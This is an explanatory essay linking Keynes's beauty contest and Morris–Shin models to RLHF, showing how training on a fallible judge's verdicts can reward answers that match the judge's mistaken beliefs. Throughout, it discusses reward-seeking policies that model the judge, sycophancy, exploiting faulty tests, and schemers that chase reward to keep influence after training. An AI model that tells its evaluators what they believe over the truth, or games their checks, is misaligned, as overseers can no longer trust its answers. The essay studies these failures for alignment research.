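# When trained AI systems learn to predict the judge instead of the truth

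## Judges, verdicts and the truth in AI training

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning. The system produces an answer, a judge scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The judge may be a person, another AI system or a short program. The truth of an answer affects training only through the judge's score, called the verdict. If the judge holds a mistaken belief, a system that has learned what the judge believes can score higher by repeating the mistake than by answering correctly.

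Economists have studied a similar problem since the 1930s. An investor who plans to sell a share in three months profits from predicting what other investors will think of it then, and their opinion can differ from what the share is worth. Economic models of this guessing give exact conditions under which the two differ. These are theorems about traders, so applying them to AI training requires checking where the comparison holds.

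The question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania illustrates the problem on a small scale. Most people say yes, but the capital is Harrisburg. In *Extracting more wisdom from the crowd*, McCoy (2018) put this question to respondents in joint work with Drazen Prelec and Sebastian Seung. McCoy's explanation is that most people recall only that Philadelphia is a large, historic city and conclude that it must be the capital, while the minority who say no probably also know the name of Harrisburg. RetailWire reports McCoy's finding that only a third of one crowd of MIT students answered correctly.

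### How a verdict changes a policy

Engineers call the system under training the policy. It is a rule that turns inputs into answers, and for any one question it amounts to a list of possible answers with a probability for each. Suppose that before training a policy answers "What is the capital of Pennsylvania?" with "Harrisburg" four times in five and with "Philadelphia" once in five. This policy knows better than most of the MIT students did, in the thin sense that its usual answer is the true one. ("Know" and "believe", said of a policy, describe how it answers across situations and leave open what goes on inside it.)

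A training step draws several answers from the policy, collects a verdict on each, and shifts the policy's internal parameters so that answers with above-average verdicts gain probability and the others lose it. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, set out the quantity that such training tries to maximise. For a single question x, in slightly simplified notation, it is

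E[ r(x, y) ] − λ · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

Here y is an answer drawn from the policy π, and r(x, y) is the reward that the verdict assigns to it. The second term is a penalty for how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, the policy before this stage of training, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. No term in the expression represents whether y is true. If training reaches the maximum, each answer's probability is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp( r(x, y) / λ ), which is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

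### Where verdicts come from

Verdicts originally come from human raters, who choose the better of two answers or score a single answer. Because people are slow and training needs many verdicts, developers usually collect a limited set of choices and fit a reward model to them. The reward model predicts which answers people would prefer, and its predictions serve as the policy's rewards. Practitioners call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method's origins to economics, philosophy and optimal control, as well as to recent machine learning.

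The usual fitting method, the Bradley–Terry model, scores answers so that the odds of a rater preferring answer A to answer B equal exp(r(A) − r(B)). Suppose the raters resemble the MIT students, and two in three prefer "Philadelphia" to "Harrisburg". Philadelphia's score is then higher by ln 2, about 0.69. Training the policy on these scores with a penalty weight of λ = 0.2 multiplies its odds of answering "Philadelphia" by exp(ln 2 / 0.2) = 32, from 1:4 to 8:1. The share of wrong answers rises from 20% to 89%, even though a third of the raters knew the right answer. With a heavier penalty of λ = 1, it rises only to 33%.

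The reward model in this example works correctly as a predictor of raters, which matters when interpreting a reward model's test results. Razin and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy as the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as a "ground truth reward", an unknown quantity that human preference data supposedly reflect. In practice, the test data are rankings by people or AI systems. If those rankings put Philadelphia above Harrisburg, a reward model that does the same counts as accurate on that pair.

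A third common judge is a language model that a developer simply asks for a verdict. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) uses judges of this type to train smaller models on short factual questions. Each judge sees the question and the answer and returns a probability that the answer is correct, and a threshold turns the probability into acceptance or rejection. The same probability can therefore lead to different verdicts. If a judge gives "Harrisburg" a probability of 0.8 of being the capital of Pennsylvania, it accepts the answer when the threshold is 0.5 and rejects it when the threshold is 0.9.

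An answer key grades the policy's answer by comparing it with a stored reference, and a checking program grades code by running it against a set of tests. Neither relies on a judge's opinion about the question, so a popular misconception cannot affect the verdict unless somebody wrote it into the key. Both can still be wrong. A comparison of text strings can reject a right answer in unexpected wording, and Yue and Vance, when they measure the truth, count an answer as right if either the key or a separate check by a strong language model accepts it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes a coding system whose test suite contains some erroneous tests, which the system must also pass to collect the full reward. Judges and keys can also be combined, for example by giving a language-model judge the reference answer before it decides.

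### What each answer earns

Yue and Vance score an answer 1 if the judge accepts it, 0 if the judge rejects it, and 0.5 if it is "I don't know". The table applies their rule to the Pennsylvania question under four judges, assuming that raters accept the answer they would have given and that one rater in three knows about Harrisburg.

| Judge | "Harrisburg" | "Philadelphia" | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
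| Answer key | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| One judge who believes Philadelphia | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| One rater drawn at random (average reward) | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| Majority vote of a large panel of raters | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

With the answer key, the rule works as its designers intend. A policy scores higher on average by answering when it is more likely to be right than wrong, and by abstaining otherwise. If a fallible judge replaces the key, answering scores higher when the judge is more likely than not to accept the answer. Under the randomly drawn rater, even a policy that is certain of Harrisburg would do better to say it doesn't know than to answer truthfully.

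With the panel, the reward for the true answer drops from 0.33 to zero. Adding raters averages out their individual errors, but here most of them make the same error for the same reason. McCoy points out that, in general, if each member of a group is less than 50% likely to be right, the probability that the majority is right falls towards zero as the group grows.

The judge's belief is fixed in the table, but a policy that answered "Harrisburg" and added convincing evidence might change the judge's mind and earn the full reward. A designer can rely on this only to the extent that the judge can tell good evidence from bad.

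### Keynes's newspaper contest

In *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936), the economist John Maynard Keynes likened professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose choice comes closest to the average preferences of all the competitors, so readers who want to win pick the faces they think others will pick rather than their own favourites. Because the others reason in the same way, a careful competitor goes further by "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes called this the third degree, and believed that some people practise the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

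A first-order belief is about the thing itself, for example, that a certain face in the contest is the prettiest or that Harrisburg is the capital. A second-order belief is about what other people believe, for example, that most readers like that face or that the judge thinks the capital is Philadelphia. A third-order belief is about what people think other people believe, for example, that the judge expects most people to say Philadelphia. "Higher-order belief" means any belief of the second order or above.

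People can know the truth and also know that most others believe the opposite. McCoy's respondents, asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, also had to predict how others would vote. MIT News' *Better wisdom from crowds* reports that many who knew the capital was Harrisburg still expected a large majority for Philadelphia. McCoy's method uses these predictions to find the truth by selecting the answer that is more popular than people predicted, which on this question is the correct "no". Knowing what others believe does no harm here, because respondents' pay doesn't depend on matching those beliefs.

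Keynes wrote that it is not sensible to pay 25 for an investment you believe is worth 30 if you also believe the market will value it at 20 in three months. Someone who buys the investment to keep can ignore the market and wait for the 30. A policy in training has no such option, because its reward arrives with the verdict. If the judge later turns out to be wrong, the policy gets no further reward unless a developer arranges one. Keynes also thought that estimating true worth took more labour and carried more risk than guessing how the crowd would behave. Something similar may hold in training wherever a judge's opinions are easier to learn than the subject. In the example of Pennsylvania's capital, however, the policy already has the right answer, and only the reward discourages it from giving that answer.

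Keynes's competitors differ from judges in AI training in that they all guess about one another, which produces higher-order beliefs. A judge with a settled opinion about Pennsylvania is not guessing about anyone, so predicting the verdict takes only a second-order belief, a belief about what the judge believes. Third-order beliefs matter when judges have their own reasons to agree with other people. Raters whose employer checks their ratings against those of colleagues may accept "Philadelphia" because they expect their colleagues to, and a policy has to reflect that expectation to predict their ratings. Economists have formulas for the outcome of such mutual guessing, which depends on how much each party gains from agreement and how good its evidence is.

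### Three policies that can look alike

Suppose a trained policy correctly names Boston as the capital of Massachusetts, and the judge accepts the answer. At least three dispositions could have produced this answer.

The policy may be truthful and report the answer its own evidence supports. It may have learned a habit that tends to please the judge, such as naming the best-known city in the state. Or it may represent the judge and give the answer it predicts this judge will accept. A policy of this last type is an evaluation simulator if it reports what the judge would believe instead of what it believes itself. All three give the same answer, Boston, when asked for the capital of Massachusetts. A question about Pennsylvania, whose capital is not its best-known city, can distinguish them, particularly if someone also tells the policy that the judge has changed.

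| Disposition | Massachusetts | Pennsylvania, judge believes Philadelphia | Pennsylvania, policy learns that an answer key will decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | Boston | Harrisburg | Harrisburg |
| Habit of naming the best-known city | Boston | Philadelphia | Philadelphia |
| Models the judge | Boston | Philadelphia | Harrisburg |

In the last column, only the policy that models the judge changes its answer when its belief about the judge changes, while the facts about Pennsylvania stay the same. Behaviour that changes in this way is called reward-seeking, and researchers test for it by manipulating what a model believes about its judge. A wrong answer alone is much weaker evidence of reward-seeking, because the habit produces the same answer.

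Training on verdicts can produce truthfulness, the habit or a model of the judge, because an answer gets the same reward however the policy arrived at it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* states the general principle that training strengthens whatever internal patterns led to the rewarded behaviour. On the Massachusetts question, the judge is right and the habit happens to give the true answer, so training strengthens all three. If a judge who knows about Harrisburg scores the Pennsylvania question, the habit loses reward and the other two gain. Where the judge is wrong, truthfulness loses reward, but the same essay gives reasons why it may survive. Training usually stops well short of the maximum reward, and many current models probably finish it without learning certain tricks that would have increased their reward, because they never happened to try them.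 If a policy never answers "Philadelphia", training cannot reinforce that answer.

Training could favour either habits or a model of the judge. Habits are quick to execute, and a small set may be enough if a developer uses only a handful of reward schemes. But habits work poorly on unfamiliar tasks, where a policy that can work out what the judge wants still gets rewarded, so training on a wide variety of tasks should favour modelling the judge. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that seeking reward is a simple goal which requires no unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. These arguments concern what training favours in principle, and they cannot establish which disposition a particular model has.

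A policy might model the judge because high verdicts are its goal, or because it seeks high verdicts to keep its influence after training so that it can pursue some other goal. The essay on behavioral selection calls the second kind of system a schemer. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns against conflating behaviour with motive when a model exploits flaws in its reward, because different motives predict different behaviour once the model is deployed.

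Some developers hope to correct a mistaken judge through debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. If the question is the capital of Pennsylvania, one system would argue for Harrisburg and the other for Philadelphia. The reward still depends on the verdict, so debate helps here only if the argument for Harrisburg can persuade a judge who initially believed the answer was Philadelphia.

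## Two models from finance: guessing what others will think

When an employer compares raters' ratings with those of their colleagues, each rater wants both to be right and to agree with the others. If the evidence is imperfect, these aims can call for different answers, and two economic models show how far apart those answers are. In a model from 2002, players earn part of their payoff by agreeing. In a model from 2006, traders gain nothing from agreement itself, but each has to sell to somebody else, which is enough to pull prices towards what everyone already knows. The algebra is mostly weighted averages.

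### Players who gain from agreement

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, study a very large group of players who each choose a number. A good choice is close to an unknown quantity θ (theta), called the state, which might be the true value of a share. Everyone sees a shared signal y, such as a published forecast, and knows that the others see it too. Each player also sees a private signal x that no one else sees. Each signal equals θ plus a random error that is zero on average. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so a higher precision means a more reliable signal. The shared signal has precision α, and each private signal has precision β.

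A player who chooses the number a loses (1 − r) times the squared distance between a and θ, plus r times the average squared distance between a and the other players' numbers. The agreement weight r lies between 0 and 1. Morris and Shin also measure each player's loss from disagreement relative to the group's average loss, so players who agree more with the others gain at the expense of those who agree less. Because one player among very many cannot move that average, each player can ignore it when choosing.

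If the only aim were to be close to θ, the best choice would be the expected value of θ, because that minimises the expected squared distance. With two targets, the best choice is a weighted average of their expected values:

a = (1 − r) · E(θ) + r · E(ā)

Here E stands for the player's own expectation and ā is the average number that all the players choose. The expected value of θ weights each signal by its precision:

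E(θ) = (αy + βx) / (α + β)

The expected value of ā depends on what the others do. Suppose they all put a weight κ (kappa) on their private signals and 1 − κ on the shared one. Their private errors cancel out in the average, so ā = κθ + (1 − κ)y. Our player knows y but has to estimate θ, and therefore expects ā to be κE(θ) + (1 − κ)y. Putting this into the best reply gives

a = (1 − r + rκ) · E(θ) + r(1 − κ) · y

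The private signal x enters this expression only through E(θ), where its weight is β/(α + β). Its total weight in the player's choice is therefore (1 − r + rκ) · β/(α + β). In equilibrium nobody can gain by departing from what the others do, so this weight must equal κ. Solving for κ gives β(1 − r) / (α + β(1 − r)), and the equilibrium choice is

a = (αy + β(1 − r)x) / (α + β(1 − r))

This is the formula for E(θ) with β(1 − r) in place of β. Players act as if their private evidence were less precise than they know it to be. Morris and Shin prove that the game has no other equilibrium.

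When the two signals are equally precise (α = β = 1) and the agreement weight is r = 0.8, the private signal's weight falls from 1/2 in the player's estimate to 0.2/1.2 = 1/6 in the player's choice. A player who sees a shared signal of 20 and a private signal of 30 believes θ is about 25 but chooses 21.7. The error in this choice is κ times the private signal's error plus 1 − κ times the shared signal's error. Since the two errors are independent and each has variance 1, the mean squared error is κ² + (1 − κ)², which rises from 0.50 for honest estimates to 0.72 in equilibrium.

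The same player would answer 25 if asked to estimate θ and paid only for accuracy. Morris and Shin call the extra weight on the shared signal "overreaction" and stress that it requires no wishful thinking or irrationality. A player who switched to 25 while the others played as before would be worse off.

Averaging the players' numbers cancels out their private errors in a large group, but not the error in the shared signal, which affects every player's number. In the example, the mean squared error of the group's average is (1 − κ)², which rises from 0.25 with honest estimates to 0.69 in equilibrium.

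The distortion occurs only when players gain from agreeing and have both shared and private evidence. With r = 0, everyone reports an honest estimate. If the players have no private signals, they all choose y, which is also their best estimate. If they all know θ, they all choose it, so they agree and are correct. Morris and Shin also consider players who gain by differing from one another. These players put too much weight on their private signals.

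### From one belief to the next

The best reply can also be unrolled. The average choice ā consists of other players' best replies, which contain their expectations of ā, and so on. Writing Ē for the average expectation across players, repeated substitution gives

a = (1 − r) · [ E(θ) + r · E(Ē(θ)) + r² · E(Ē(Ē(θ))) + … ]

With r = 0.8, a player's own estimate of θ determines 20% of the choice. The player's belief about the others' average estimate determines 16%, the belief one order higher determines 12.8%, and still higher orders determine the rest. The shared signal gains weight at every order because it is the best clue to what the other players think.

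Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, work out how fast this happens. They begin with the rule that what a person expects today to believe tomorrow, on average, equals that person's expectation today. Someone who expected to hold a higher estimate tomorrow would have reason to raise today's estimate. The rule fails for the average expectation of many people with different evidence.

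Let θ be 30 and the shared signal 20, with both kinds of signal equally precise. Individual estimates of θ vary with the private signals, but they average (20 + 30)/2 = 25. Suppose everyone then guesses that average. Each person knows that it lies halfway between 20 and θ but doesn't know θ, so they use their own estimate of θ instead. These estimates average 25, so the guesses average (20 + 25)/2 = 22.5. If everyone next guesses the average of those guesses, the answers average 21.25.

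In general, the k-th order average expectation is

Ē^k(θ) = (1 − μ^k) · y + μ^k · θ, where μ = β / (α + β)

The weight on the truth is μ^k. With equal precisions, that is 1/2 for k = 1, 1/4 for k = 2 and 1/8 for k = 3. As k grows, the weight goes to zero and only the shared signal is left, even though every individual's estimate of θ is as good as before. The formula assumes normally distributed errors. With other distributions, a single step can move away from what the shared evidence alone would imply, but the chain still ends there as long as people start from the same prior beliefs.

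Allen and colleagues also describe the process as a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. In this picture, a counter starts on a square marked "truth". Each time another "the average expectation of" is added, the counter stays there with probability β/(α + β) and otherwise moves to a square marked "shared signal". It can never leave that square, because everyone knows the shared signal y and so the average expectation of y is y. The probability that the counter is still on "truth" after k steps equals the weight on the truth after k rounds of averaging.

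### Why trading produces such chains

In the model of Allen and colleagues, third-order expectations matter in a market because traders leave early. An asset pays out θ after several rounds of trading. In each round, a new generation of traders buys the asset, then sells it to the next generation one round later and leaves. Every trader sees the past and current prices, the shared information and one private signal.

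Traders who buy in the last round collect θ, so the price they pay reflects their average expectation of θ. Traders who buy one round earlier collect the last price, so they pay according to their average expectation of the next generation's average expectation. Each earlier round adds a link. If T is the last trading round, the price in round t is

p(t) = Ē_t( Ē_{t+1}( … Ē_T(θ) … ) ) − a term for random supply

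The random supply keeps prices from revealing θ completely. Traders still learn something from prices, which weakens the influence of the shared signal, so the weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 describe a limiting case. As traders become more averse to risk, they respond less to their own evidence, so prices carry less information and the model approaches that case.

Short of that limit, the price, averaged over the random supply, is further from θ than the traders' average estimate in every round except the last. The price moves towards θ in small steps as the payout approaches. At the opposite extreme, when traders no longer mind risk or their private signals become perfectly precise, prices reveal θ.

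The traders' short horizon affects the price. Allen and colleagues also solve a two-round version in which the same traders stay until the payout. When supply is very noisy, the expected price in both rounds equals the traders' average estimate of θ, which is 25 in the example above. With short-lived traders, the expected price in the first round is 22.5. If traders sometimes have to sell early, prices lie in between. The size of this effect in real markets is less certain. Allen and colleagues cite simulations suggesting that the difference between long-lived and short-lived traders may be fairly small.

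Bacchetta and van Wincoop (2008), in *Higher Order Expectations in Asset Pricing*, extend the idea to a share that pays dividends indefinitely. A dividend s periods away enters today's price through an expectation of order s. They define the "higher order wedge" as the gap between the actual price and the price that would result if first-order expectations replaced all the higher ones. If the public news about a company is too favourable, most investors find that their own evidence is less favourable than the news. They suspect that others have seen something better, and buy because they expect the market to be too optimistic next period.

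The wedge is largest when private evidence is of middling quality. Similarly, in the formula for Ē^k, the first- and second-order average expectations differ by μ(1 − μ)(θ − y), which is greatest when μ is one half and disappears when private signals are either worthless or perfect. Differences in evidence alone do not guarantee a wedge. Bacchetta and van Wincoop point to models with a strict hierarchy of information, in which some traders know more than the rest but higher-order expectations still reduce to first-order ones.

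### How many steps people take

In both models, people follow a chain of beliefs to its end. Experimenters use a number-guessing game based on Keynes's contest to test how far people actually follow it. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Someone who expects random guesses, averaging 50, should pick 33. Someone who expects everyone else to reason that way should pick 22, and the next step gives 15. Researchers call these levels 1, 2 and 3, with the random guesser at level 0. Someone who continued this reasoning without limit would pick 0.

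First guesses in Nagel's 1995 experiment averaged 36.7, according to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026). Nobody chose 0, and only 6% of participants guessed below 10, according to the review of such experiments in *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025). Guesses fell towards 0 over repeated rounds in which participants could see earlier results.

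A high guess doesn't necessarily mean that a player reasoned only a few steps. If the others average 37, the winning number is about 25, so even a player who could reason all the way to 0 should not choose it. In a version with two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Yet only 11.9% of 168 students and 37.7% of 130 professionals at conferences on decision-making chose 0, in data that *The Influence of Human-inspired Agentic Sophistication in LLM-driven Strategic Reasoners* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) uses as a benchmark. Many people therefore miss steps in the reasoning, whatever they think of their opponents.

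Guessing games have no private or shared signals, so they test the models only indirectly. The economists Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann tested the models more directly in an experiment published in 2014, which they analyse further in *Limited higher order beliefs and the welfare effects of public information* (2015). Participants played the Morris–Shin game in pairs. In each round, the computer drew a number between 50 and 450 and gave each participant two equally precise signals of it, one private and one shared with their partner. A participant's payoff fell with the squared distance between their choice and the number, and between their choice and their partner's. The experimenters varied the agreement weight r.

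They count levels differently from the guessing game. A level-1 player reports an honest estimate of the state, which puts equal weight on the two signals. A level-2 player gives the best reply to level-1 partners. The table shows the average weight participants put on their private signal, next to the predictions.

| Agreement weight r | Level 1 | Level 2 | Equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
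| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.24 |

As the theory predicts, participants relied less on their private signals as agreement became more valuable, but they stopped well short of equilibrium. At r = 0.75, their average was close to level 2, but individuals varied widely: about 22% weighted the two signals equally, another 22% fell between levels 1 and 2, and 12.5% ignored their private signal.

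The derivation of the Morris–Shin equilibrium shows how this affects the predictions. If the others put a weight κ on their private signals, the best reply is to put a weight of (1 − r + rκ) · β/(α + β) on one's own. Honest estimates are level 1, and applying the expression repeatedly gives the weights at higher levels. With equal precisions and r = 0.8, the weights at levels 1 to 4 are 0.50, 0.30, 0.22 and 0.19, approaching 0.17 at equilibrium. The mean squared errors are 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.69, approaching 0.72. A group that stops at level 2 therefore has a little over a third of the extra error it would have at equilibrium.

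The same reasoning shortens the chains in the asset market. A trader who thinks only about what the next buyers will believe θ to be, and not about the buyers after them, forms a second-order expectation even when ten rounds remain. If everyone trades like this, with equal precisions and nothing to learn from prices, the weight on the truth stays at 1/4 instead of falling almost to zero.

### Misjudging the evidence

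Limited depth softens the distortion only if people judge the quality of their signals correctly. Baeriswyl and Cornand (2015), in *The Predominant Role of Signal Precision in Experimental Beauty Contests*, tested this with 108 participants in Lyon, who played in groups of six. The private signal was always within 10 of the true number, while the shared signal was within 5, 10 or 20 of it, depending on the stage. In every round, participants gave their best estimate of the number and then made a separate choice whose payoff also depended on agreement. The table shows how much weight they put on the shared signal in their estimates and choices. The choices are from the twelve groups with an agreement weight of 0.85.

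| Shared signal | Estimate: predicted | Estimate: observed | Choice: predicted | Choice: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More precise than private | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Equally precise | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Less precise than private | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.61 |

When the signals were equally precise, the result resembled Cornand and Heinemann's. In six other groups with an agreement weight of 0.5, the average choice was close to equilibrium, at 0.66 against a predicted 0.67. When the shared signal was poor, however, participants relied on it more than fully rational players would have. Their honest estimates already gave the poor signal more than three times the weight it deserved, and the wish to agree increased that weight further. Baeriswyl and Cornand can explain most of the choices with one to four levels of reasoning, provided that level 1 is the estimate participants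 actually gave rather than the correct one.

For anyone using the Morris–Shin formula to predict behaviour, misjudging a weak shared signal is a more serious problem than limited depth of reasoning. People who stop reasoning early end up between their honest estimate and the equilibrium, so the formula still sets a bound, but misjudging the signal can take them past it.

### Language models in guessing games

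Language models tend to guess lower than people do. Alekseenko and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, play 16 versions of the number-guessing game 50 times each. The prompts described opponents like those in earlier experiments with people. The models adjusted their guesses to the opponents and the rules, but they played closer to equilibrium than the original participants had and assumed their opponents were more sophisticated than human players assume. Teo summarises the gap as guesses of around 18 against a human average of 37. A guess of 18 is too low against those people, because two thirds of 37 is about 25. None of the models recognised that 0 is the best choice with two players, so their low guesses are poor evidence that they had analysed the game.

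A model's apparent depth also depends on its prompt. Trencsenyi and colleagues collected over 2,000 responses to the two-player game from 25 set-ups, most built on Claude 3.5 Haiku or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some prompts gave the model no role, while others gave it a short description or a full biography of a student or an expert. Some set-ups made the model write down what it expected of its opponent before choosing. In the most elaborate set-up, Haiku came within 0.02 levels of the average human depth. Sonnet, the more capable model, missed it by roughly one to three levels, and adding detail to its prompts did not reliably help.

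A model's average guess can match the human average even when the guesses are distributed differently. Teo ran Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and found that each concentrated its guesses at one or two points, whereas people's guesses were spread over several levels of reasoning. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model's output more random, widened the spread around its usual guess but didn't produce a human mixture of levels. These models are small by current standards, and stronger ones may behave differently. Still, it is doubtful that copies of one model can stand in for a panel of people who reason to different depths.

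All these studies use a game that textbooks and papers have discussed for decades, so a model may reproduce the usual answers from its training data. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) addresses this with four new or altered games in which each level of reasoning, up to at least level 9, leads to a different move. In one, each player requests an amount from 50 to 70 and receives it, plus a bonus of 24 if the request is exactly 2 less than the opponent's. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player for 68, a level-2 player for 66, and so on down to 50 at level 10.

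When the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned, three of the four models tested (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and DeepSeek v4 Pro) chose the right move in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 41% to 54%, mostly because it stopped one level short when the task required more than four levels of reasoning, though its individual steps were correct. According to Zhang and Sarkar, people in such experiments reach about four levels at most.

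The models did far worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves. Even with fairly consistent opponents, accuracy ranged from 80–91% in the request game to under 3% in a bargaining game. Models were right more often when they explicitly considered what the opponent expected of them. DeepSeek v4 Pro, for example, chose correctly in 21% of the trials where it did this and in 10% of the others.

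A policy in training is more like the model in this second test, because it receives verdicts but no description of how the judge reasons. However, it may receive many thousands of verdicts instead of 30 moves, and training can fit its answers to them without any step-by-step reasoning about beliefs. A model that fails to infer an opponent's depth from a short record might still learn to predict a judge very well.

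Deeper reasoning does not always help either. Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026), in *Not Yet*, ran tournaments in which more than 200 people and a set of language models each divided 100 campaign trips among nine states, winning a state by sending more trips there than the opponent. People took all top ten places, including in a tournament with equal numbers of human and model entries. Deeper reasoning helped only when it reached the level needed against the field of opponents, and going further brought no clear benefit. The best reply in the Morris–Shin game also depends on what the other players do. With equal precisions and r = 0.8, a player who can reason without limit should put a weight of 0.30 on private evidence if everyone else reports an honest estimate. The equilibrium weight of 1/6 is best only if all the others use it too.

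## Describing a training set-up as a guessing game

Before applying a formula from finance to a training run, a designer has to work out who is guessing about whom. The designer needs to record whose opinion each participant who influences the reward has to predict, what evidence they see and what they gain from. The designer also needs to know whether a judge takes into account how the policy chooses its answers.

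Suppose a developer trains a policy by RLHF and pays the human raters a bonus when their choices match those of the experts who wrote the rating guidelines. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe comparison with experts as the main method of quality control for such raters, and point out that preference data typically have no true label to check choices against instead.

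| Party | Has to predict | Evidence | Gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The reward model's score | The question and what it learned in earlier training | A high score |
| Reward model | The raters' choices | The text of the question and the answers | A close fit to past choices |
| Rater | The expert's choice | The text, the guidelines, personal knowledge and look-ups | A bonus for matching the expert |
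| Expert | Nobody | The text, personal knowledge and more time | A fixed salary |

The shared signal includes everything that both the policy and the judge rely on, such as a popular belief or web pages that both models trained on. The judge's other evidence is an independent check only if its errors are unrelated to those in the shared signal. For example, a judge who looks up a popular belief on the website that spread it has no independent check.

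No paper seems to fully apply the finance models to reward models, but an older model of office life comes close. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have an incentive to conform to their supervisor's opinion when firms rely on subjective evaluation. In the version in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss wants an employee to estimate a number that nobody will ever learn exactly, so the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's own, noisier estimate.

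A more recent attempt, *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026), treats several answers sampled from one language model as respondents with private signals. Those signals are drawn from the model's belief, which may be wrong, so the method addresses whether the answers are honest more than whether they are true.

The derivation below combines the boss's pay rule with the weighted averages from finance. The algebra is easy to check, but because this application is new, no experiment has tested how well the derivation describes a trained policy.

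### A judge with some evidence of its own

Suppose a developer asks a policy how many hours a programming task will take. The policy and the judge have both read the project plan, which gives 20 hours. This is the shared signal y, with precision α. The policy has also read the code and, from that alone, would estimate 30 hours. This is its private signal x, with precision β. The judge hasn't read the code but has a record of how long a similar task took, which the policy cannot see. This is the judge's independent check z, with precision γ. Each signal equals the true number of hours θ plus an independent, normally distributed error, and nobody has any other information.

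The judge's best estimate weights its two signals by their precisions:

J = (αy + γz) / (α + γ)

The policy loses reward in proportion to the squared distance between its answer a and J, so its best answer is the value it expects J to have. It knows y but has to guess z. Since z is θ plus an error that averages zero, the policy's best guess of z is its own estimate of θ, which is E(θ) = (αy + βx)/(α + β). Its best answer is therefore

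a = ( αy + γ · E(θ) ) / (α + γ)

The private signal x enters only through E(θ). Its weight in the answer is

[ γ / (α + γ) ] · [ β / (α + β) ]

and the shared signal has the remaining weight. The second factor is the weight that x would have in an honest estimate. The first is the weight that the judge puts on its own check. What the policy learned from the code thus affects its answer only to the extent that the judge's check is likely to confirm it.

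With α = β = 1, the results are:

| Precision of the judge's check (γ) | Weight on x | Answer, in hours | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 22.5 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 23.75 | 0.53 |
| Infinite | 0.5 | 25 | 0.5 |

A judge with infinite precision knows θ, as if it were grading from a correct answer key, and the policy then reports its honest estimate. A judge with no check of its own rewards the policy for repeating the project plan. The first improvement to the judge matters most, because raising γ from 0 to 1 removes three quarters of the avoidable error.

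A more knowledgeable policy cannot make up for a weak judge. If α and γ stay at 1 and β rises from 1 to 9, the mean squared error of an honest estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.1, but that of the best-rewarded answer falls only from 0.625 to 0.325. Even a policy that knows θ exactly gives an answer halfway between θ and the project plan, with a mean squared error of 0.25. The judge's independent evidence limits how much of the policy's knowledge reaches the answer, and this limit matters more as the policy improves.

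The judge also has to keep the check hidden. A policy that can see z will calculate J and report it, ignoring the code. With all three precisions equal to 1, this lowers the answer's error from 0.625 to 0.5, but the judge learns nothing because the answer only repeats its own estimate. Overcoming Bias similarly argues that bosses who reveal their estimate before an employee starts work lose their way of encouraging effort.

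Any reward that falls off equally on both sides of J leads to the same best answer as squared distance, because the policy's belief about J is a normal distribution. For example, if the judge accepts any answer within two hours of its own estimate, the best answer is still 22.5 when γ = 1.

### A judge who reacts to the answer

The calculation assumes that the judge's estimate is fixed before the judge sees the answer. This fits a frozen reward model that scores numbers by their distance from a stored estimate, but a person or a language model may revise the estimate after reading the answer.

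Suppose the judge averages the answer with y and z, as if it were another independent piece of evidence. The best answer is still 22.5, because the judge's estimate moves the same fraction of the way towards any answer, so the answer that was closest to the estimate before is still closest. But the judge now counts the project plan twice, once directly and once through the policy's answer.

Users of chatbots can make the same mistake. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a user who tells a chatbot their hypothesis and receives examples tailored to it. A perfectly rational user who treats these examples as independent evidence becomes more confident without getting any closer to the truth.

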